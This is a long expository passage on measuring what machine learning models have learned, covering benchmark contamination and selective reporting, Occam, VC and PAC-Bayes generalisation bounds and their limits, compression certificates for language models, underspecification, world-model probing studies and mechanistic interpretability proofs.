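A developer can also raise a score without contamination by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Suppose a company has twenty versions that would each solve 80% of tasks in the long run, and it tests each one on 500 tasks. A single score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the best of the twenty scores will be about 83.3% on average. If any two versions are both right or both wrong on 90% of the tasks, the best score will average about 81.9%.

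So similarity between models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and two or three points can decide which model leads a ranking. The company could correct the score by testing the winning version once on new tasks, but a reader who doesn't know about the other nineteen versions can't correct it.

### Settling a disputed score

The most direct check for contamination is a new test written after the model's training has ended. But a lower score on it doesn't prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder, as the new ImageNet images were for the classifiers. Comparing the model with one trained before either test existed helps separate these explanations. Suppose the disputed model scores 12 points lower on the new test than on the old one, while the older model scores only 4 points lower. If the harder questions affect both models equally, the new test seems to be about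 4 points harder, and the other 8 points of the drop may come from contamination.

A random split avoids that assumption. The test's creators can write 2,000 questions at once, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If a model trained later does much better on the published half, a difference in difficulty can't be the reason. For a model that scores about 80%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 3.5 points. To keep the other half secret, an independent group should run the test without giving the developer the questions.

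To account for selective publication, readers need a record of every attempt. With a complete record, they can apply the correction for a fixed list, or at least see that the published score was the best of twenty. Kaggle could give Roelofs and colleagues such a record because contestants had to submit their predictions to its server to get a score. Anyone can run SWE-bench Verified on their own computers, so a complete record for that benchmark would depend on developers reporting their failed attempts.

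## Whether training data alone can rule out memorisation

Secret test questions and complete records of failed attempts are hard to arrange. They would be unnecessary if anyone could work out a model's population error from the model and its training data. Training error isn't enough, because a table that stores every training case has no training error. But a rule much shorter than the labels can't be such a table, and learning theorists have used this fact to derive a guarantee about new cases. The guarantee depends on what the learner fixed before seeing the data, and theorists disagree about whether any such guarantee can cover neural networks.

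### The Occam bound

Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a guarantee of this kind in 1987 and named it after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. In the simplest version, the learner has a list of N rules, fixed in advance, and returns one that fits all n cases in the sample.

1. Call a rule bad if its population error is ε or more. A particular bad rule fits one random case with probability at most 1 − ε. It fits n independent cases with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
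2. The list contains at most N bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most N × e^(−εn).
3. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives n = (ln N + ln 20) ÷ ε. With that many cases, there is at least a 95% chance that every rule on the list that fits the sample has a population error below ε.

For a list of 2¹⁰⁰ rules and an ε of 5%, n is (69.3 + 3.0) ÷ 0.05, or about 1,450 cases. The list is too long for any computer to try every rule, but doubling its length adds only about 14 cases to n.

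Step 2 applies the Bonferroni correction again, this time to every bad rule instead of to coin flips. If the grower's computer searches a million rules and finds one that fits every tray, the upper bound on that rule's error is 57% with twenty trays, which is useless, and 1.7% with a thousand.

A similar argument covers rules of different lengths that make some mistakes. If the grower fixes a description language in advance, a rule with an L-bit description gets a share 2⁻ᴸ of the 5% risk. These shares add up to at most 1, as in the counting bound for compression. With Hoeffding's inequality in place of step 1, the population error R and the training error r then satisfy, with 95% confidence,

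R ≤ r + √((L ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2n).

By this formula, the 20-bit window rule that got 100 of 1,000 trays wrong has an error of at most 19.2%, and the 400-bit rule that got only 20 wrong has an error of at most 39.4%. Testing the window rule on 1,000 new trays would have given a margin of 3.9 points instead of 9.2, so the bound from training data alone is looser but still informative.

A stored table can fit its training data perfectly with no useful guarantee about its error on new data. Storing 1,000 arbitrary labels takes at least 1,000 bits, and there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules of that length. If one of them fits all 1,000 labels, the fit guarantees only that its error is below 50.1%, which is about the error rate of a coin flip.

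### Few rules or simple rules

In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that simple rules are more likely to be true. The proof relies on the rules being few, not on their being simple, and short descriptions matter because there are few short strings.

To show this, Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to n. For n = 1,000, this leaves 168 rules, one for each prime below 1,000, and most of them have astronomically large numbers. If one of them fits 1,000 trays perfectly, its error is below about 0.8%, by the same three steps. The formula m^(m^m) could itself count as a short description of these rules, but Shalizi adds that a randomly chosen list of the same size would work equally well, and most rules on such a list would have no short description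 except their place on it.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* quotes Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that the role of simplicity in these results was "only incidental to the analysis". It also discusses Daniel Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which picks from a small set of complicated rules and gets a similar guarantee.

Tom Sterkenburg, who wrote that paper, agrees that the theory gives no reason to prefer a simple rule to a complicated one, but he defends a preference for small hypothesis classes. If the grower wants her training errors to be a reliable guide to population errors, she needs a class that can't fit everything, and a smaller class gives a better guarantee for the same data. This is a reason to write down what she knows about seeds as a short list of candidate rules, though it doesn't imply that the list contains a good one.

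In a 2026 sequel, he adds that training errors will probably show when a small class has no good rules. Training errors are close to population errors for every rule in such a class, so none of its rules is likely to have a low training error. He uses the same reasoning to justify giving up some fit for simplicity, as the grower does if she prefers the window rule's limit of 19.2% to the more detailed rule's 39.4%.

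Sterkenburg also warns that the 95% describes what will probably happen when someone draws a sample, not the probability that the rule she ends up with is good. If all 2¹⁰⁰ rules are bad, every perfect fit is misleading, and the theorem implies only that perfect fits will be rare. To conclude anything about her particular rule, she needs a further argument, such as that either the rule is good or something improbable has happened.

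### VC dimension and networks that fit anything

The rule "trays within x metres of the window sprout" has infinitely many versions, one for each x, so counting rules doesn't help. But on 1,000 trays these versions produce at most 1,001 different labellings, because moving the cut-off changes a label only when it passes a tray. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that counting labellings can be used instead of counting rules. They compared the sample with an imagined second sample, so they had to consider only the finitely many labellings of the two samples.

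The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the distance rules, because no cut-off can make the nearer of two trays fail and the farther one sprout. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the number of labellings of n cases that the class can produce grows no faster than about nᵈ, out of 2ⁿ conceivable ones. A guarantee for every source is possible exactly when d is finite, and it requires on the order of d/ε² cases. Sterkenburg prefers the VC dimension to description length as a measure of simplicity because it doesn't depend on how the rules are described. A class can also have an infinite VC dimension with only one adjustable number, as curves of the form sin(αx) do.

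For large neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least on the order of the number of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). With a million weights and an ε of 5%, d/ε² is 400 million cases. Networks often have more weights than training cases, and then the bound on their error exceeds 100%. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes bounds over the whole space of weights as vacuous for such networks, and reviews attempts to consider only the part that training visits.

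In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing the labels of its 50,000 training images with random ones. The networks still reached zero training error, but they classified only about 10% of new images correctly, as expected from guessing among ten categories. With the true labels, the same kind of network classified well over 80% of new images correctly.

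A certificate that uses only the hypothesis class and the training error cannot give a useful error bound for these networks. The bound would be the same whether the network was trained on true or random labels, and it would have to be about 90% to be valid for the random ones. A certificate that also depends on the trained network might do better. Recording 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits. A network that has fitted them all must contain at least that much information, but one that has fitted the true labels may contain much less.

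However, a model that memorises every training case doesn't necessarily predict badly. The nearest-neighbour method stores all its training cases. Shalizi's notes on *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* cite a classic result by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart that, with enough data and under smoothness assumptions, the method's error is at most twice that of the best possible rule. If the best rule has a 5% error, the nearest-neighbour method has at most a 10% error.

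Theorists disagree about whether accurate learners must sometimes memorise. In this debate, a model memorises if one can tell from it which cases it trained on, when each is paired with a fresh case from the same source. In 2024, Attias and colleagues constructed problems for which every accurate learner memorises a large part of its training data under at least one source. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reply that any such learner can be replaced by one that doesn't memorise under any source and has a comparable generalisation gap. They construct the replacement by randomly projecting the original model onto far fewer dimensions and rounding the result.

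### Narrowing the class to what training produces

In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that the older theory, already challenged by the random-label experiments, can fail even if we count only the models that a particular training method tends to return. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have one informative part and many dimensions of noise.

1. Train the classifier on a sample. It learns the informative part, but its weights also pick up the noise in that particular sample.
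2. On new cases, the fresh noise has almost nothing in common with the old noise, so its effects nearly cancel and the classifier is almost always right.
3. Now build a second sample by reversing the noise in every training case and leaving the informative part and the labels alone. The classifier gets all these cases wrong, because the reversed noise lines up against its weights.
4. The second sample is as likely as the first, since the noise is symmetric.

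So for a typical sample, some typical trained classifier gets every case in the sample wrong despite having almost no population error. Any bound on the gap between training error and population error that holds for all typical classifiers at once must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100%, even though the gap is tiny for the classifier actually trained on that sample. This result covers one kind of guarantee in one simple setting. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* whether any other kind could do better.

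### What no estimate can do

Gastpar and colleagues respond to a 2020 paper by Jiang and colleagues, who tested more than a dozen published bounds on neural networks and found none consistently close to the true error. Gastpar and colleagues consider every possible way to estimate a model's population error from the training sample, the model and the hypothesis class. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all sources. They prove that if the sample size n is at most half the VC dimension d, every estimate is wrong by at least about (d − n) ÷ 4d, which is 1/8 or more, in a large share of situations.

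Suppose a greenhouse has 2,000 equally common kinds of tray, and a coin flip set the true label of each kind. The hypothesis class contains every possible labelling of the kinds, so its VC dimension is 2,000. The grower has 1,000 trays, so at least half the kinds are missing from her data.

1. A stubborn learner has a favourite labelling, which it returns whenever it fits the sample. Suppose the favourite happens to be the truth. The learner's population error is zero.
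2. A guessing learner copies the labels in the sample and fills in the rest with its own coin flips. It gets about half the unseen kinds wrong, so its error is about 25% or more.
3. In both cases, the grower has 1,000 labelled trays and a complete labelling that agrees with them and is otherwise random. Every combination of sample and labelling is equally likely to come from either learner.
4. Her estimate therefore can't depend on which learner she has. Whatever number she gives, it is at least about 12.5 points away from either zero or the guessing learner's error.

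In the general theorem, an estimate must fail at least half the time either for stubborn learners that are right or for about half of all pairs of a source and a learner that fits its sample perfectly. A cautious method can always report a large error, and Gastpar and colleagues think this explains why so many published bounds are loose. A bound valid in all situations has to allow for the bad ones because it can't separate them from the good ones.

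They stress that the sources needn't be strange. The trays could be photographs from a standard collection. The problem is hard because the labels may have any relation to the photographs. The "large share" comes from counting every labelling equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. If the labels in real collections follow simpler patterns, a bound could be tight for most of those collections.

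The theorem doesn't apply to held-out tests because they use additional data. In the greenhouse, testing a few dozen new trays would be enough to tell an error of zero from an error of 25%.

### When a learner can't know that it has succeeded

The stubborn and guessing learners are different programs, so knowing which one produced the labelling might help. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that even complete knowledge of the algorithm isn't always enough. If an algorithm does well on certain sets of rules, no estimate of its error can be accurate for all sources.

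The main example uses parities, which are rules that output whether an odd number of switches in a chosen set are on. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules. Any two disagree on exactly half of all switch settings, so a learner that returns a parity is either right on every setting or right on only half, which is no better than guessing.

Each new case rules out at most half of the remaining parities, so after 99 random cases at least two remain. Suppose exactly two remain and only one of them ignores the last switch. A learner that prefers parities that ignore the last switch will return that one. If every parity was equally likely at the start, the learner is right half the time, and the data and its answer are the same whether it is right or wrong. The grower could estimate the learner's error at 25%, which is always off by 25 points, or guess either zero or 50% and be off by 50 points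 half the time.

For a family of learners with preferences like this, the paper proves that some source makes any estimate wrong by at least 25 points with probability at least 14%. With eleven possible labels instead of two, a similar result holds for errors of about 45 points, and estimates do little better than random guesses. The result applies to at least some neural networks, because neural networks can represent parities and some can provably learn a suitable subset of them with standard training methods.

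In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), the same four researchers ask which algorithms escape this limit. They begin with another negative result, summarised in their slides for the paper. For any class with a large enough VC dimension d, there is a set of rules and sources with the following property. If a learner always picks from that set when one of its rules fits, any estimate made from at most √d ÷ 10 cases has at least a one-in-six chance of being wrong by at least 25 percentage points. For a VC dimension of a million, that covers samples of up to 100 cases. They leave open what happens with samples between that size and the VC dimension.

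Their positive result is that an algorithm has a tight bound if it is stable enough, meaning that removing several training cases barely changes its loss. They also relate tight bounds to how much the loss can still vary once the sample is known. In the parity example, the loss varies as much as it can, because the error is zero or 50% with equal probability. But using the positive result requires knowing that the algorithm is stable for the source in question, and Luo and Barber's work suggests that running the algorithm many times won't establish this.

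### Certificates for language models

Other researchers have returned to the Occam bound and looked for short descriptions of particular trained networks. The related *PAC-Bayes* bound covers learners that return a probability distribution over rules. It replaces the length of the description with a measure of how much that distribution differs from one fixed in advance. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites work by Dziugaite and Roy and by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues as examples where such bounds are tight for deep networks.

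*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) gave the first certificates better than guessing for language models. A network starts training from random weights that anyone can regenerate, so only the change from those weights needs to be described. Compressing that change alone wasn't enough to certify how often the model's top guess for the next token is right, so the researchers also restricted training to a small number of directions in weight space. The combination gave useful bounds for models with more than 800 million weights.

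The formula also has to change. A language model's loss, measured in bits per token, has no upper limit if the model gives the correct token almost no probability. The usual remedy is to mix a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. Tokens in a document aren't independent draws either, so theorists use a different inequality in place of Hoeffding's. The main quantity is C, the length of the model's description divided by the number of training tokens. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the limit on the gap between training loss and expected loss as

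C ln V + (Σ + √2) × √C,

where V is the number of different tokens, Σ depends on how much the loss varies, and C and the gap are in natural units (one unit is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose a model has twenty training tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the best performance from a given amount of computing, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Leaving out Σ, which would make each gap somewhat larger, the formula gives these values:

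| Description length per weight | Certified gap, in bits per token |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 19.5 |
| 4 bits | 2.9 |
| 1 bit | 0.9 |

Guessing uniformly costs 15.6 bits per token, so a 32-bit description certifies nothing. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reached useful bounds by rounding each weight to four bits. Qiu and colleagues reached about one bit per weight by describing how to retrain the model instead of listing its weights. Their method works as follows:

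1. A "student" network starts from known random weights. At each step, it generates many candidate batches of text, using a public random seed so that anyone can reproduce them.
2. A "teacher" network, which has trained on real text, picks one of the candidates in such a way that its picks are distributed like the teacher's own output.
3. The student trains on the chosen batch, and the description records only the number of that candidate. This takes few bits when student and teacher already nearly agree.
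4. Anyone with the list of numbers can repeat the training and obtain exactly the same student, without the teacher or the real text.

The length of the list depends on how much the teacher had to correct the student, not on how many weights the student has. At a fixed level of performance, larger networks had shorter descriptions, even when they had a hundred times as many weights. Increasing model size and training data together improved the certified limit on the loss. When a model trained on the same 100 million tokens many times, its training loss kept falling but its description grew faster, and the certified limit was best after about one pass.

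These certificates cover the student but not the teacher, so a company that trains a model in the ordinary way can get a guarantee only for a copy trained by this method, which may perform slightly differently. Writing out the list would take far too long with large batches, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the disagreement between the two networks. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the list's expected length, and argue that the actual length would stay very close to the expected one.

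Lotfi and colleagues claim to have disproved the idea that larger language models are simply better at regurgitating their training data. Their bounds rule out a model that has only stored its training text, since it would do badly on new text, but not one that has stored some of it. A billion-weight model described with one bit per weight has a billion bits. If a passage takes about four bits per token to store, that is room for 250 million tokens, or just over 1% of the model's 20 billion training tokens. The bounds concern average loss, so they would hold equally for a model that could recite that 1% word for word.

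### Why both results can be true

Gastpar and colleagues proved that no generalisation bound can be tight for every learner and data source when the model class is rich enough. This doesn't rule out the compression certificates, which only need to be valid for every model and informative for some.

In the greenhouse with 2,000 kinds of tray, an arbitrary labelling takes about 2,000 bits to describe. If a learner returns one that fits 1,000 trays, the Occam bound limits its error to about 75%. That bound is valid but very loose for the stubborn learner whose favourite labelling was the true one, since its error is zero. If a learner with the same class and sample size instead returns the 20-bit window rule, and the rule fits all 1,000 trays, the bound puts its error below 1.7%.

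A certificate is sometimes possible even for parities. Suppose the learner first tries the parities that use only the first 80 of the 100 switches. There are 2⁸⁰ of these, and a wrong one fits 99 random cases with probability 2⁻⁹⁹, so the chance that at least one wrong parity fits is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in half a million. If the learner finds a parity on this shorter list, the grower can be confident that it is exactly right, although 99 cases can't single out one rule among all 2¹⁰⁰. If it finds none and returns some other parity, she can only report a limit of 50% on its error, which will be too high whenever the learner has guessed correctly. The earlier learner was impossible to check because it preferred half of all parities, and data generated by a parity in the other half often fitted a preferred one too.

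Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised learners state the sources or algorithms for which it should be tight. They accept that others may not care about uniform tightness, because it is often easy to see whether a bound is informative for a particular model.

A compression certificate depends on a prior assumption, the choice of description language, but a poor choice makes the certificate useless rather than false. If the grower's language gives short descriptions to rules about seed packets and long ones to rules about warmth, her limits for good rules about warmth will be weak, but they will still hold with 95% confidence. For this to be true, she must choose the language before she sees the labels, and her trays must be independent draws from the source she cares about.

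Failing to find a certificate is not evidence of memorisation, because a good rule may be as long as the botanist's. The grower would then need to test the rule on held-out trays to find out that it works.

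## Whether good prediction shows that the rule was learned

Suppose the grower tests the window rule on 1,000 new trays and it predicts all of them correctly. This is excellent evidence for the fitted-model claim, since the rule's error in this greenhouse is very probably below 0.3%. Theorists disagree about whether the result also supports the rule claim, that she has found what makes seeds sprout.

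A defender of the prediction view can treat the rule claim as a list of fitted-model claims, one for each greenhouse where the true rule holds, and test them one at a time. Critics reply that the list never ends, and that people want to know whether to trust a model before they use it somewhere new, which requires evidence about how the model works.

### Differences that a test set misses

If two rules disagree about one tray in a thousand, the chance that 1,000 random test trays include none of the disputed ones is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, both rules get the same score, whichever is true. To have a 95% chance of including at least one disputed tray, the grower needs about 3,000 trays. If the rules disagree about one tray in a million, she needs about three million.

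More trays don't help if the rules disagree only about cases the source never produces. If the heating pipe keeps every tray near the window warm and leaves every distant tray cool, no test in that greenhouse can distinguish the window rule from the warmth rule. Similarly, no tray sown before 2030 can distinguish "sprout" from "sprail".

The same thing happens in language models. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small transformer on strings like "aaabbb", which follow a counting rule (as many a's as b's) and an ordering rule (no a after a b). They then had it finish strings such as "abaa", which already break the ordering rule. Strings like this never occur in the source, so the test loss doesn't depend on how a model finishes them. A model that follows the counting rule would balance the letters, for instance by adding two b's. Over 20 training runs, the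 transformer did so 43.7% of the time on average.

The researchers also trained two more versions, one with extra examples that encouraged following the counting rule on such strings and one with extra examples that discouraged it. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the original 43.7% to the transformer's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well.

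### Equally accurate models that diverge

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this problem in practical systems in their 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained the same kind of image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The classifiers had almost identical accuracy on the usual test images, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions. The researchers found similar differences in medical classifiers, for example when eye scans came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

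In a simple model of an epidemic, people catch a disease, recover and become immune. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the infection rate minus the recovery rate, so rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day produce the same early curve as rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Testing both versions on held-out days from the first few weeks will therefore show no difference between them. But about 94% of the population eventually catches the disease under the first pair of rates, and about 58% under the second.

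In this example, the distribution shifts even though the model is used in the same place, because the epidemic continues past the period the data came from.

### What the orbit predictor learned

The orbit study by Vafa and colleagues tests more directly whether good prediction shows that the rule was learned. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted each planet's next position with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet hadn't moved.

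The researchers then tested how the network would generalize to a new task from only a few examples. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends on its *state*: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small data sets, each with 100 labels calculated from the state by a different simple formula, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had learned to rely on the state, these copies would give similar answers for planets in similar states. But they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

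The gravity test worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained the network further to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun, using about 9,000 simulated systems.
2. A program searched for a short formula that reproduced the network's predictions from the two masses and the distance r between them. Newton's formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r².
3. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance has no effect.
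4. As a check, they gave the true states to a simple nearest-neighbour method. The same search then recovered Newton's formula from its predictions on all five samples.

The nearest-neighbour check shows that the force examples were enough for a learner that already had the right variables, but not that the network could have worked out those variables from the orbits. A planet's mass barely affects its own path around a much heavier sun, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled moments from every test system in the training data. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass and still didn't recover Newton's law.

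Another objection is that the training data fit two rules equally well, "continue the ellipse" and "apply Newton's law". The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path with Kepler's equation, so every planet followed an exact ellipse and the two rules always gave the same predictions. Training on this data would therefore not favour Newton's law unless the network's inductive bias already did.

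*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original network also represented space poorly. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. The best linear estimate of a bin's position from the network's internal values explained only 86% of the variation in position. A network needs an accurate measure of distance to calculate a force that depends on it.

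They trained their own transformers on exact coordinates, using a simpler task with one planet and a fixed sun. To find out what these networks represented, they used *linear probes*, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. The table gives the share of variation that the best probe explained.

| Past positions available to the network | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
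|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network with 100 positions represented the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, yet it made the more accurate long-range predictions. Here, choosing the model that predicted best would mean choosing the one further from Newton's account.

The success with two positions is less surprising than it looks, because a network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict well. For short time steps, a planet's next position is roughly twice its current position, minus its previous one, plus its acceleration times the square of the time step. The sun's mass was the same throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes can find only quantities that researchers already know to look for.

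*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises the separate concern that retraining a network to test it can corrupt the physics it had learned. Vafa and colleagues varied the amount of retraining only for networks trained on the board game Othello. The transformer's results changed little between 50 and 500 retraining steps, which makes gradual damage a less likely explanation there but doesn't rule out damage in the first few steps.

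The Othello results also show how a network can learn part of a rule. Networks trained only to predict moves nearly always preferred legal ones. When the researchers retrained these networks to draw the board, the networks often got some pieces wrong but drew a board with the right set of legal moves. Pretraining on moves still helped a great deal with other questions about the board. For example, it raised the transformer's accuracy at telling which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

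In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that understanding comes in degrees, and that deep networks often have a "fractured" understanding made up of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. This view fits the orbit and Othello results better than saying that the networks either learned the rule or learned nothing. It also fits the finding that a predictor with limited computing power can have high epiplexity even when the rule behind the data is short.

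### Learning a rule and storing facts

A learner can both learn a rule and memorise cases. An English speaker knows the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and has also memorised that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a learner that has to do both in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Most of its training labels follow a single linear rule, but a fraction ε are set by coin flips and stand for isolated facts. The learner doesn't know which labels are which. The researchers measure how well it applies the rule to new cases and how many of the random labels it can recall.

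If ε is 20%, a learner that knows the rule but has memorised no labels gets 90% of the training labels right, because half the random labels match the rule by chance. A training accuracy of 100% therefore proves that the learner has memorised some labels, but it may still have learned the rule.

Farné and colleagues find that overparameterised learners can both learn the rule and memorise the facts, because they have spare capacity for the facts. However, there is often a trade-off: *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, can improve the learner's use of the rule but make it forget facts. Only some designs do as well as possible on the rule and also recall every fact. In experiments with CIFAR-10 photographs, features learned by deeper networks made the trade-off much milder.

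Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, calculate how much information a model needs to tell arbitrary facts from plausible falsehoods. Suppose true claims are a tiny share of all plausible ones, and the model's confidence scores contain b bits of information per fact about which claims are true. If the model accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a share 2⁻ᵇ of the false ones. With four bits per fact, it accepts at least one in sixteen of the false claims. A rule can't replace this information, because by assumption the facts follow no rule. Learning rules also uses some of a model's limited capacity, so a model can learn a rule well and still make false claims about individual facts.

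When researchers don't know what a model was trained on, they need another way to detect memorisation. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) changed programming questions in small ways that a person would ignore, and recorded the largest sudden drop in the quality of a model's answers. They hypothesised that, as a question changes, a memorised answer fails abruptly while an answer based on a general rule gets worse gradually. They tested eight models on 19 benchmarks.

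StarCoder, a programming model, had scores of up to 0.8 on some benchmarks, including APPS, which supports the method because APPS was part of its training data. Scores on Defects4J, a set of software bugs that many researchers suspect is contaminated, were 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other program-repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may be generalising.

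The researchers acknowledge that a sharp drop in performance can also mean that a model knows too little about the subject to handle a slightly different question. A small drop is ambiguous too, because a model that fails the original question has little room to get worse. Tests on models with fully known training data would make the method more convincing.

### Reconstructing the algorithm

Researchers can also support the claim that a model learned the rule by working out how it calculates its answers, an approach called *mechanistic interpretability*. They have studied modular addition in particular detail. Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7.

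Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer trained on this task in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others for thousands more passes through the data. Then its test accuracy rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network worked roughly as follows:

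1. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of 2πk/113 times the number. It does this for about five different values of k.
2. For each circle, it combines the positions of the two numbers to get the position of their sum. This uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct answer.
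4. It adds up the scores from all the circles. On a single circle, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. An answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another, so the total separates them clearly.

The researchers checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's calculation. The network failed without the parts that used these circles but still worked without the other parts. They also found that the algorithm based on circles developed gradually during the long period of poor test accuracy, while the network was still relying on stored answers. Test accuracy jumped suddenly when training removed most of those stored answers. Someone who saw only the test scores would have thought the network was learning nothing for most of that period.

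A computer can check this network's answers to all 12,769 sums, so nobody needs the explanation to establish its accuracy. The task is useful for testing whether researchers can reconstruct an algorithm when they already know the right answers.

Later work showed that an explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that while some networks trained on modular addition add two angles, others take the midpoint between two points on a circle and use its direction to find the answer. Small changes to a network's design or training settings can determine which method it learns. In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. So even when a network is tiny and gets every sum right, researchers can disagree about how best to describe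 what it learned.

Probes alone can't settle such disagreements, because a network may contain information it doesn't use. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) makes this point about training data designed to strengthen a particular internal mechanism in language models. Researchers should also check that the behaviour they care about depends on that mechanism.

An intervention gives better evidence. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes an experiment on a transformer that had learned to predict the motion of an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The researchers found that the transformer represented a standard formula for carrying the motion forward in time. When they edited that representation, the predictions changed in the direction the formula implied. This is evidence that the transformer uses the formula, although it may also use other methods.

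### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used explanations of how networks work to prove guarantees about their accuracy. They studied 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on every list proves exactly how accurate it is, but the number of lists grows rapidly with their length.

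The explanation of these networks is that they pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A shorter proof uses this explanation to deal with many lists at once:

1. For each possible largest number, calculate the least attention it could receive when the other numbers are as distracting as possible.
2. Calculate how much the smaller numbers and the unexplained parts of the network could favour a wrong answer.
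3. Count a group of lists as correct only if the largest number still wins in this worst case.

Some of the proofs needed a number of steps proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, while better explanations gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was the many small errors the explanation didn't cover. In practice these errors partly cancel, but in a short proof the researchers had to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer.

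If the grower only wanted to know such a network's average accuracy, testing it on 10,000 random lists would take less work than a proof and give a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. A proof has no sampling error, and its length and strength show how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. But a proof of 95% accuracy still allows about 840,000 wrong answers. It also covers only a specified set of inputs, so it guarantees nothing about lists longer than those in the set.

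Proofs can also help researchers judge rival explanations. Two groups had proposed different algorithms to explain how networks had learned to combine permutations, which are reorderings of objects. Wilson Wu and colleagues gave a more complete explanation in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). For permutations of five objects, their proof ran three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

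The networks in these examples have far fewer weights than a current language model and were trained on tasks with exact answers. Even a proof method that took little compute would need a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody can write down every input that a language model may receive or a formula for the correct response.

### Whether every striking pattern has an explanation

Inspection can fail because researchers haven't found the explanation or because none exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to know whether it's possible for no explanation to exist.

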